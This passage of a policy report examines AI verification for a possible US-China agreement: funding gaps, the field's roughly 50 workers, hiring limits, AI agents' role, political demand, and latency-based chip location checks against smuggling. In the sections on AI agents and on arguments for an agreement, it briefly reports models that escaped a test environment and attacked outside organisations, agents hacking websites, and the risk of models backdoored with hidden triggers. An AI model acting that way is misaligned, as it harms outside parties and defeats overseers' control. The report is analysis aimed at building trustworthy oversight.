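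The other large gap is Chinese funding. Every funder in the table is American or British, or is a private donor working through organisations based in those countries. Chinese researchers have written about verification with colleagues abroad, so some Chinese institutions are presumably paying for their time. Chinese funding matters as much to a US-China treaty as the money counted here, because each side would want to build, or at least inspect, the equipment the treaty relied on.

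## How many people can do the work

The estimate that barely 50 people work on AI verification worldwide comes from IFP, which did not explain how the count was made. The 50 might include students and part-time researchers, and might leave out people at AI companies and intelligence agencies who do similar work without publishing it.

The figure is probably about right for public technical work. Mauricio Baker of RAND and Tom Milton of Amodo both commented on IFP's report and would likely notice a large mistake. Perrigo (2026) also wrote of "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, an article for TIME. But the number depends heavily on who is included. Lucid Computing has fifteen staff, so counting all of them would make one start-up nearly a third of the field.

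### What the workshops show

Two workshops drew similar or larger numbers. About 40 people attended a two-day workshop in Berkeley initiated by the Future of Life Institute. They were independent researchers and staff of companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits, and at least two came in a personal capacity, so verification was not necessarily their job. In May 2026, more than 100 people attended AViD, a one-day workshop in San Francisco. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held it alongside a major computer security conference, so security researchers already in town could easily attend.

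Attendance at the workshop overstates how many people work full-time on verification. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), the event's own page, shows that the organisers also invited research funders, policy specialists and independent evaluators. Seven of the eleven listed speakers worked at universities, where verification competes with teaching and other research for their time. The workshop also covered more than treaties, and much of the day concerned how a company could prove which version of its model is running.

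Suppose that 20 of 100 attendees worked on verification full time, 40 gave it one day a week and 40 came to learn or to look for projects to fund. Together they would have been equivalent to only 28 full-time workers. These shares are assumptions, but they show how a crowded workshop is compatible with a field of 50.

The two attendance figures cannot be added together either, because Gabriel Kulp, who co-wrote the RAND working paper on verification, went to both workshops. The AViD organisers list him under RAND on one page and under MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, on another. Adding up each organisation's staff to estimate the size of the field could therefore also count him twice.

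*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. Even if all 50 people in verification worked full time, they would amount to about one-twelfth of the number in technical AI safety.

Counting by job title would produce a far larger but misleading number. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that counts of AI workers by occupation or skill mix people who build AI with people who only use it. The title "verification engineer" is an even worse guide, because in the chip industry it usually means someone who checks a chip's design for errors before the chip is made, and few of these engineers have worked on a treaty.

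### The skills a project needs

The field needs several kinds of specialist, and most of them learned their trade for another purpose.

| Specialist | Work in AI verification | Usual employers |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of programmable chips | Builds network taps from chips whose circuits can be changed after manufacture | Defence contractors, trading firms, chip companies |
| Data centre network engineer | Decides where a tap can go without slowing the cluster, and how to handle encrypted traffic | Cloud and AI companies |
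| Hardware attack specialist | Opens sealed cases, alters chips and extracts secrets from power use, then designs ways to detect such tampering | Universities, security firms, intelligence agencies |
| Applied cryptographer | Makes zero-knowledge proofs cheaper and extends them to claims about training | Universities, cryptography companies |
| Formal-verification researcher | Proves mathematically that a device's software or circuits do what their specification requires | Universities, chip and software companies |
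| Machine-learning engineer | Makes repeated runs of a model match closely enough for recomputation | AI companies |
| Arms-control veteran | Works out what each government would let the other side see, record and question | Governments, international agencies, think tanks |

The kind of programmable chip in the first row is called a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). At Berkeley, engineers discussed whether to build taps from FPGAs or from smart network cards, which are easier to use in experiments but offer weaker security. Choosing between them requires knowing both the hardware and how a state might attack it, and few people know both.

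The specialists would also be spread thinly across many problems. Baker and colleagues listed eleven selected challenges for on-chip features, network taps and analog sensors. Dividing 50 people evenly among them would leave fewer than five for each, and nobody for cryptographic proofs. Some of the 50 would also have to act as attackers, because engineers are poor judges of their own designs. Amodo is working on network taps, recomputation, power analysis and methods of wiping memory at the same time, and would like to see "many more teams" build competing systems.

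Another sign of the shortage is that a non-expert wrote an introduction to the field because he thought it would fill a gap. David (in Somerville) (2026) published *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* on 1 December, after starting to read about the subject in early November. He offered to direct readers elsewhere if experts wrote something better.

### Why the right people are hard to hire

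Most people with these skills already have a good job. KORE1, an American staffing firm, reports that roughly half of the FPGA vacancies it handles in 2026 are with defence contractors, suppliers to intelligence agencies or makers of radiation-resistant aerospace electronics. AI companies and chip start-ups compete for many of the other engineers.

Advertisements show what these rivals pay. All four of the following are for engineers who check chip designs, the closest large trade to building verification hardware:

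- OLIX's *Digital Design Verification Engineer* (2026), for a start-up developing optical AI chips, offers $170,000 to $285,000 a year plus equity.
- Celestial AI's *Verification & Emulation Methodology Engineer* (2025), for a company that makes connections between chips, offers $185,000 to $225,000 plus equity.
- SambaNova's *Design Verification Engineer* (2026), for a maker of AI chips, offers $120,000 to $200,000 plus equity.
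- Built In's *Verification Engineer*, for an unnamed start-up working on large AI clusters, offers $160,000 to $220,000 for a senior engineer.

The midpoints of these ranges average about $196,000. Four advertisements are a small sample, and they list the pay offered, not what anyone earned. Still, they suggest that the $400,000 per engineer-year assumed earlier, which included overheads, would cover a competitive salary. A non-profit would find it harder to match the equity, because it has no shares to give.

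Training someone from scratch takes too long to help soon. Homebrew's *Compute Verification Lead*, an advertisement for a senior post at an AI chip company, lists more than ten years of experience as a bonus. The post also calls for familiarity with how chips multiply and round numbers, which would help with recomputation because it has to allow for rounding differences.

Confidentiality agreements further reduce the number of people who can do the work. An engineer who leaves a chipmaker may know how its chips communicate but be forbidden to use that knowledge to build a network tap. A project that hired such an engineer would still need the chipmaker's consent.

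Security clearances can restrict people in a similar way. Someone who has attacked hardware for an intelligence agency may need official approval to publish a method or discuss it with foreign colleagues, which is a serious limit in a project meant to satisfy two rival governments. American export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, and many defence jobs are open only to citizens.

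A rough calculation shows how these limits combine. Suppose 1,000 FPGA engineers in one country have the skill to design a network tap. If half do defence work that they cannot easily leave or discuss, 500 remain. Confidentiality agreements might rule out a fifth of those, leaving 400. If one in ten would give up a secure job for a short grant, 40 remain. If a quarter of those need a visa that the employer cannot arrange, 30 remain.

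Only the estimate that half the engineers work in defence is based on data, and KORE1's figure describes vacancies rather than engineers. The calculation still shows which limits money can ease. Permanent posts at market pay might persuade three in ten engineers to switch instead of one in ten, which would triple the final pool to 90. A charity could not recruit the 500 in defence at any salary, although a government could lend some of them.

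### Fellowships and retraining

The main ways into the field are short fellowships. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) described an eight-week programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a stipend of $1,200 a week. Suggested projects included finding which hardware signals best reveal AI training when the operator is trying to hide it, and checking whether existing chips are really too insecure to use in a treaty. MIRI also wanted to use the programme to identify full-time recruits.

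A MATS fellowship that ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026 paid $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. MATS's *Lucid Computing* describes one of its research streams, which covers the design of verification schemes and attacks on secure hardware, including what someone with physical access to a machine can achieve. The mentors are Lucid's two co-founders, who also run the company. Few people have experience in this work, and teaching takes time they could spend building.

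These stipends suit students better than established engineers. Both come to about $60,000 over a full year, half the lowest salary in the four advertisements, although MATS also provides housing and meals. The *AI Security Fellowship* is a four-month, part-time program for experienced cybersecurity professionals that requires no background in AI and pays a total stipend of $1,000 to $2,000. Participants can keep their jobs, so it is a cheap way to find out who might want to change fields, but they will not produce a working device in a few hours a week.

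Visa rules exclude some applicants. MIRI could not sponsor visas. The think tank IAPS, which runs the *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, cannot provide American or British work visas, but it accepts remote fellows from many countries. MATS offers immigration support for its Berkeley office. Remote work is a reasonable substitute in policy research and software, but it works poorly for engineers who need to handle the equipment.

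Some jobs now exist for people who finish this training. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring researchers and engineers to build prototypes in spring 2026. The summary also listed small research grants, a week-long hackathon in Cambridge where participants could meet employers, and an incubator run by Coefficient Giving for people who wanted to start or join an organisation. Someone finishing a fellowship in 2026 therefore had only a few places to go, and a hiring freeze at one employer could remove a good share of them.

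### The missing Chinese counterpart

Participants at Berkeley described the AI safety community in mainland China as young but growing, and a Chinese community working on treaty verification as "essentially nonexistent". However, China has many chip designers, network engineers and cryptographers who could learn the work.

A purely Western field can't finish the work, no matter how many people it has. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recomputation on machines that both sides supply, so each country would need its own engineers. IFP acknowledges that foreign governments might trust the technology less if the American government helps develop it. Ideally, IFP would have several governments take part, or at least observe, but it considers speed more important.

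The joint papers by Chinese and foreign researchers suggest that the Berkeley description may already be somewhat out of date, but they are far from showing that a Chinese laboratory takes network taps apart.

### Is the shortage of talent really a shortage of money?

There is a good argument that money would bring in the engineers the field lacks. Such engineers exist, they change jobs for better pay, and the field has offered them mostly short grants and student stipends. Hiring 20 of them at $285,000, the top of the advertised range, would cost $5.7 million a year in salaries alone, while the whole 2024 hardware round came to $4.1 million. The field has never been able to make such an offer, so its failure to recruit is weak evidence of how many people would accept.

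AI safety research also suggests that such fields can grow. Its technical side roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from 300 to 600 full-time equivalents. At that rate, 50 people working on verification would become 100 by 2029. That would be too slow for a government that wanted equipment within two years, but a field this small could grow faster if a few employers each hired a dozen people.

Prizes can draw on specialists without hiring them. IFP cites ZPrize, an industry competition that paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography and made every entry public. ZPrize could draw on an existing community of cryptographers who had their own computers. A prize for network taps would attract fewer entries, because competitors would first need an AI cluster to attach the taps to.

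Money helps much less when another institution controls the person or the knowledge. A donor can outbid a trading firm for an FPGA designer, but cannot hire a serving intelligence officer to attack a prototype, release an engineer from a chipmaker's confidentiality agreement or create a Chinese team that Beijing trusts. Experienced leaders are also scarce in the short run. New recruits need someone to choose their problems and check their work. In June 2026, Cankaya was still asking researchers whether they agreed on objectives and on which threats to plan for.

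For ordinary engineering, the talent shortage looks largely like a shortage of steady, well-paid jobs, though it would seriously weaken that conclusion if jobs paying $285,000 stayed unfilled.

### What AI agents can take over

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do a large amount of software engineering. IFP describes an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given similar time. Anthropic was testing its own models, on a problem where software could measure progress. Software can also measure progress on several verification jobs, including writing programs to analyse network traffic, training a classifier to recognise workloads from power readings and speeding up cryptographic code.

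Formal verification may benefit most from AI agents. An agent can write a mathematical proof that a program follows its specification, and a small, trusted checker can confirm the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is developing tools for large numbers of agents to do this. In late 2025, language models produced verified code for 82 per cent of test problems in one programming language but only 27 per cent in another, according to the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025). Its author used an AI model to rewrite the summaries and did not check them. Newer models probably do better.

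People still have to decide what the proof should establish. Proving that a tap records only the agreed data doesn't help catch a cheat if the agreement left out a type of traffic the cheat could use. The proof also covers only the design, so someone must check that the manufactured device matches it.

Agents can help attackers as well. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. A verification team with such a model would need fewer people to search its own code. The inspected party would probably have one too, so the equipment would have to withstand stronger attacks.

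Physical work is much harder to hand over to AI agents. A person has to fit the tap, open the sealed case, attach probes to a chip and guard the room. Agents can run many experiments through a test rig once somebody has built it, but they cannot replace the rig or the building.

A hypothetical prototype takes ten engineer-years, six for software and four in the laboratory. If agents cut the software work by 80 per cent, to 1.2 engineer-years, the total falls to 5.2. The project then needs about half as many people, but more than three-quarters of the remaining work is in the laboratory. Hardware engineers and attack specialists would be harder to do without, and a programmer with no access to equipment would add less than before.

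Lack of trust limits the use of agents even in software. The most capable models come from companies that a treaty would inspect, and IFP warns that someone could train a model to behave normally until a hidden signal makes it act against its users. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked outside organisations. A government would be rash to let a rival's model write unchecked code for a device that handles its most valuable secrets, so human experts it trusts would still have to review whatever a checker cannot prove.

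## Whether governments want an agreement they would need to verify

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has publicly offered to let the other check anything. Some people conclude that weak political demand is holding back AI verification. Others reply that governments hesitate because reliable checks don't exist yet, and that better tools would create demand.

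### A ladder of commitments

What a government has bound itself to do is better evidence of political demand than what its leaders say about AI. Commitments form a rough ladder, and each rung requires more checking than the one below it:

- **Talk.** Governments meet and exchange views, which leaves nothing to check.
- **Notification of incidents.** Each government promises to warn the other when something goes badly wrong. If one stays silent, the other may never find out.
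- **Declarations.** Each government lists its large data centres or training runs, and the other needs evidence that the list is true and complete.
- **Monitored limits.** Governments restrict an activity, such as the size of training runs, and let the other side check with inspectors or equipment.

Only agreements with declarations or monitored limits would create much need for network taps, recomputation or inspectors. The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) is of the most demanding type and would restrict dangerous AI research as well as training.

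| Event in 2026 | Place on the ladder | Who would do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* request by AI company leaders, July | None, as it asks for tools | Not settled |
| Dario Amodei's proposals, September | Monitored limits, as a later goal | Outside evaluators, then governments |
| US-China AI dialogue, September | Talk | Nobody |
| US-China incident channel, September | Notification | Nobody |
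| White House accord with six companies, September | Closest to declarations, but only inside the United States | Auditors hired by the companies |
| Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI, November | None, as it is a limit without monitoring | Nobody |

### What the AI companies have offered

The *Pacing the Frontier* request came from leading figures at all the major AI developers on 28 July. According to Amodo, they asked the American government to support tools that would help people deliberately pace automated AI development. A government could support such tools without accepting any limit on its own companies. But the request does show that some leading figures at the companies whose data centres a treaty would open to inspection want these tools.

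Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry had no need to slow down together.

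*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the sequence of steps that Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Governments would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The American and Chinese governments have started with alerts, the last of these steps.

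The White House accord involves more checking than anything the two governments have agreed with each other. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it voluntarily, and on 3 December they met officials to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company promised to have an internal safety-monitoring team and an external auditor in place by 31 December. An independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

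The accord should create paid work for people who test declared models. It will create less work for engineers who build tamper-resistant devices, because each company hires its own auditor and neither side expects a hostile state to interfere.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

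Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in the United States in September. The governments set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN.

Presidents Trump and Xi backed the talks at a Washington summit a few days after the first round. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House promised a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, as well as a communication channel for incidents. On the morning of the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

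Neither government's public description of the agenda mentions verification. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American plans that Bessent outlined on 10 November were sharing good practice for testing models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and setting up direct alerts. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke more generally of risks and benefits. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted closer coordination on security risks and wanted AI to always remain under human control.

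Sharing test methods could still make verification easier later. A treaty that requires models to pass safety tests needs both sides to agree on the tests and on what counts as a pass. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers shared test methods one of the most valuable things the talks could produce, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Both countries would benefit even without verifying each other, since each would get better tests for its own models.

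EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has publicly explained who will staff the incident channel, which incidents qualify or what should happen after an alert. Until they define a reportable incident, neither side can show that the other has broken its promise.

The two countries are preparing for the dialogue through their trade negotiations, under ministers who mainly handle tariffs and investment. These ministers could discuss verification, but they would need to bring in engineers, military staff and intelligence agencies before they could agree on how to do it.

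In November Trump and Xi appeared to go beyond talking. Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described a rule against launching any major military operation without human involvement.

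That rule is a real but weak limit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments must also decide which operations count as major.

The rule requiring human control over strikes would create little demand for AI verification even if both governments put it in writing. Counting chips or rerunning a training job cannot show whether an officer approved a strike or simply accepted a machine's recommendation. Inspectors would need to see military command systems, which a government is very unlikely to open to a rival.

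Outside observers expect little progress toward stronger agreements soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also thinks a sweeping slowdown is unlikely, but suggests that cooperation on the most dangerous risks may be possible.

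Britain may try for something broader. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on an AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

### The case that demand is the limit

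Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, judge in their essay *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026) that missing technology limited nuclear verification but that the main obstacles were political, both within countries and between them. They expect the same to be true of AI verification.

Writers on AI often confuse civilian nuclear safeguards with arms control verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, whereas arms control verification lets rival states check each other. Arms control verification can be very intrusive, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the worldwide monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A company's willingness to admit auditors therefore does not show that its government would admit a rival's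 inspectors.

For AI, the case that demand is the limit has three steps:

1. Governments could already check some commitments, because inspectors and intelligence agencies can do part of the work without new technology.
2. The American and Chinese governments have not publicly proposed even these checks.
3. So they lack the will to verify, and new equipment would have no user.

Events in 2026 mostly support the second step. The American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. The talks continued despite this and a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, so the wish to talk seems fairly strong. But nothing public suggests that either side sought a commitment with checks.

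A government's refusal of existing checks would not fully show that it opposes verification, because those checks are crude. It might refuse to let foreign inspectors walk through its data centres but accept a device that reveals only a few agreed facts.

### Arguments for and against an agreement

People who want an agreement argue mainly that it would provide more time. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, considers time scarcer than chips, energy or capital for anyone trying to keep AI under control. Commercial and geopolitical pressure makes it hard for one country to slow down alone, so the United States and China would have to do so together.

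A narrower argument is that governments would want a way to verify that an intrusion by AI agents was a mistake. OpenAI has admitted that its AI agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. An alert would help, but a government that suspected an attack would also want evidence that the alert was honest.

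Some Chinese experts share the sense of urgency. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, believes the two countries are beginning to agree that AI safety is important and urges both governments to move quickly.

Perfect verification would answer only some of the arguments against an agreement. Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead. Verification would address much of the worry about China, because both countries would face the same rule and each could see the other obeying it, but it would not address the worry about innovation.

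Verification would not settle the argument about keeping a lead. Bessent considers the technological lead of American AI companies the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Someone who holds that view could reject a cap on training even if China were certain to respect it, because a cap stops the leader first and gives the follower a chance to catch up.

Others object to who would hold power under an agreement. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to poorer countries. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, told the council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger danger than powerful AI. When OpenAI's models attacked his company, safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using those models in its defence,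 so it turned to an open Chinese model. Roytburg adds that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification standards that OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for.

Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In November he called the technology almost completely good, though he added that people had to watch it. If he expects limits on AI to destroy most of its benefits, he has no reason to want those limits verified.

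### Why Beijing may distrust a safety proposal

Many Chinese commentators doubt that American interest in AI safety is sincere. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and others argued before the September summit that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Their suspicion has some basis, since American officials discuss shared risks while restricting the chips China needs. Loosening those restrictions was among Xi's main requests at the summit.

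Beijing's view of a limit would depend on its form. Freezing every country at its current level would keep the leader ahead, whereas under a fixed ceiling the follower could keep growing after the leader had reached it. China therefore has more reason to accept a ceiling than a freeze, and the United States has more reason to prefer a freeze.

Declaring chips could also be awkward for China because an honest list of its AI data centres would help American officials identify any chips that had arrived in breach of export controls, and would show how well Chinese chipmakers were replacing foreign suppliers. Better verification makes such a list harder to falsify, so it might make China less willing to provide one. An amnesty for chips already in the country would remove part of the problem.

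### Whether working tools create demand

The opposing view is that verification technology can make governments willing to agree. Shih and colleagues argue more cautiously that verification gives countries more confidence that others are keeping their commitments, and so could widen the scope for cooperation between the United States and China. Harack and colleagues offer the 1987 missile treaty as a precedent.

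The full argument needs four premises:

1. Some governments would accept limits if they were sure that their rivals would too.
2. Doubt about rivals' compliance, or fear of what the checks would expose, is what stops them.
3. Engineers can build tools that remove the doubt and expose little.
4. Officials would trust those tools soon enough to change their position.

Some evidence supports the first premise, but most of it concerns companies. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Trump and Xi have both spoken in favour of human control, but neither has named a limit he would accept on his own country's AI development.

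The second premise is only partly true. Asia Society lists five concerns that could upset the talks: intent, access, verification, security and relative advantage. Good tools would address verification directly and ease concerns about access and security, because a device can reveal less than an inspector would see. They would not change what either government intends or which gains more from a limit.

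The third premise is still a forecast, since few tools have gone through adversarial testing. The fourth depends on who builds and tests the tools, because an American device that Chinese engineers have never taken apart would do little to persuade Chinese officials, however well it worked. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts, and Shih and colleagues discuss how to develop mechanisms that both countries trust.

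Washington and Moscow may have accepted the missile treaty's extremely intrusive inspections because they had already decided they wanted the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had political and economic reasons to seek a deal. Better verification probably helped, but the case does not show that it would have been enough to produce a treaty without him.

If each of the four premises has a 60 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 13 per cent (0.6⁴). The 60 per cent figure is only an assumption, and the premises are probably linked, because a government eager for limits would also be quicker to trust the tools. Even so, someone can find every premise plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Participants at the Berkeley workshop reached no consensus on whether working tools would produce political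 will.

Early technical work can be justified even if it doesn't create political demand. The Institute for Progress pointed out that no organisation is responsible for readiness. That would be a problem whatever made governments ask for the technology. Panda and McKeon also urge AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. So people who think politics is the main obstacle can still support prototypes, as preparation for a political change that happens for other reasons.

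### What would tell the two views apart

The most direct test of whether governments want an agreement is to offer them a commitment that existing methods can check reasonably well. For example, each side could declare its largest data centres, and the other could compare the list with satellite images and records of electricity supply. If officials refused, poor technology would be a weak explanation. If they agreed to this but rejected a cap on training because they could not detect cheating, better tools would clearly be useful.

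Trump's reported public objections concern American leadership and freedom from regulation, and do not include the difficulty of checking on China. For now, that favours the view that political demand is the limit. But politicians do not always give their real reasons, so the reasons officials give in private would also help settle the question. A negotiator's repeated questions about what a network tap could detect would be better evidence than a speech.

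Spending is another sign of whether the American government wants an agreement. Supporting prototypes would cost it very little and would not commit it to any treaty, so if it ignored the July request, which came from the companies themselves, the likely explanation would be a lack of interest. If it paid for prototypes and its negotiators later proposed stricter commitments, that would support the claim that tools create demand, especially if nothing else had changed.

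The test must allow for other events. Suppose a team demonstrates a working device in March, an AI system causes a disaster in April, and governments open treaty negotiations in May. The device may have made the negotiations possible, but the disaster would be a more obvious cause. Small changes during quiet periods, such as a request for a second demonstration, would be easier to interpret.

### Demand after a shock

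A serious incident could raise political demand for verification much faster than any prototype could. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that military AI mistakes will keep killing people until a catastrophic error makes everyone reconsider. He would prefer that governments work out now how such errors could start or prolong a war.

The incidents of 2026 have had a modest effect so far. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer, and the incident channel followed in September. In about eight weeks, Trump went from leaving AI as it was to announcing joint guardrails, while technology outages were causing him political trouble at home. The timing suggests a connection, though he may also have wanted something to announce after his trip. A president can change his language faster than engineers can build and test new equipment.

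Even if a secure processor takes under two years, as Scher and Thiergart estimate, a team that started in December 2026 might not finish until late 2028, about a year after the Manchester summit. The five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues thought necessary would last until late 2031. Governments that wanted a verified agreement in Manchester would have to rely on inspections, intelligence, whistleblowers and whatever equipment engineers had already tested.

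Developing a verification device before a crisis makes governments want it shortens the wait afterwards. Suppose a device needs 15 months of design, prototyping and testing, then nine months of manufacture and installation. Governments would wait 24 months if engineers started only after the crisis, but nine if the first 15 months of work were already complete. The actual saving would be smaller, because data centres change their chips often and engineers would have to adapt an older design.

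A crisis can also destroy demand for an agreement. If Chinese agents disabled an American hospital network, the United States might treat it as an attack and break off the talks. The same incident could lead to negotiations if both governments already had a working channel, an agreed definition of an incident and some way to examine what the agents had done. Computer logs would then be more convincing than a promise, provided the side holding them could show that nobody had altered them.

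## Export-control enforcement as domestic demand for chip verification

The American government wants to know where AI chips are even though it has no agreement with China to verify. Its export controls bar the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers, but smugglers evade them by sending chips to a permitted country and then on to China. The government doesn't need China's consent to look for these chips, because it can make location checks a condition of sale.

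### The evidence of smuggling

Most estimates of the scale of chip smuggling come from journalists. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports location checks, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China during three months of 2025. If we assume each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 33,000 chips. Baker and colleagues worry about projects that use thousands of chips, so one quarter's smuggling could supply several such projects. FDD Action also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

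In the best-documented case, American prosecutors in 2026 charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald 2026) describes the indictment, which says the men had already shipped the real servers when inspectors were due, so they set out non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. This seems to be the "multi-billion dollar scheme" that Jeffrey Kessler described to Congress in July. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

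The replicas worked because the inspectors relied on what they could see. Location verification uses a secret key inside a working chip, and that key is much harder to copy than a sticker.

A location check would miss some evasion. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, China's Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia did not design or sell those chips, so no Nvidia tracking system would have detected them.

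### How a chip shows where it is

The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It needs a secret key stored in the chip and a set of landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known places:

1. The chipmaker gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but cannot forge it.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
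3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The random number is new each time, so nobody can record an old answer and replay it.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance and compares it with the place where the owner registered the chip.

Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance:

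maximum distance = delay × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose an owner has registered a chip in Singapore and a server there receives the chip's answer after 3 milliseconds. The chip can be no more than 300 km away, so the answer came from outside mainland China. A chip on the main island of Hainan, in southern China, would be about 2,000 km away and would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer.

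A cautious verifier would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in empty space, because radio links are faster than glass fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time then allows a distance of up to 150 km, so the 3-millisecond response puts the chip within 450 km. A chip in Hainan would still need more than 13 milliseconds to respond.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the maximum because cables take indirect routes, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Measuring from several servers narrows the area further, but the method can identify only a country or region, not a building. Scher and Thiergart rate its precision as relatively low.

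This is a practical problem near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply from the chip in under 1 millisecond to be sure that the chip was in Vietnam. Even a server across the city from the chip might not get a reply that fast over an ordinary connection.

A fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a chip in China or from one next door on a congested network. The verifier therefore has to choose a cut-off. If it accepts answers of up to 25 milliseconds to avoid false alarms in Singapore, a chip in Hainan with a direct private cable could pass at 20 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald warn about this use of "dark fibre", or installed but unused cable. They recommend dense networks of servers near high-risk countries, which would allow a stricter cut-off.

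Someone who controls a landmark server can also cheat by reporting false times. Someone who extracts the secret key from a chip can copy it to an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the chip to China. Reinstalling an older version of the chip's software might also disable the check, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that Nvidia's H100 chip is adequately protected against this. The method also fails while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they have to be switched on and connected to respond.

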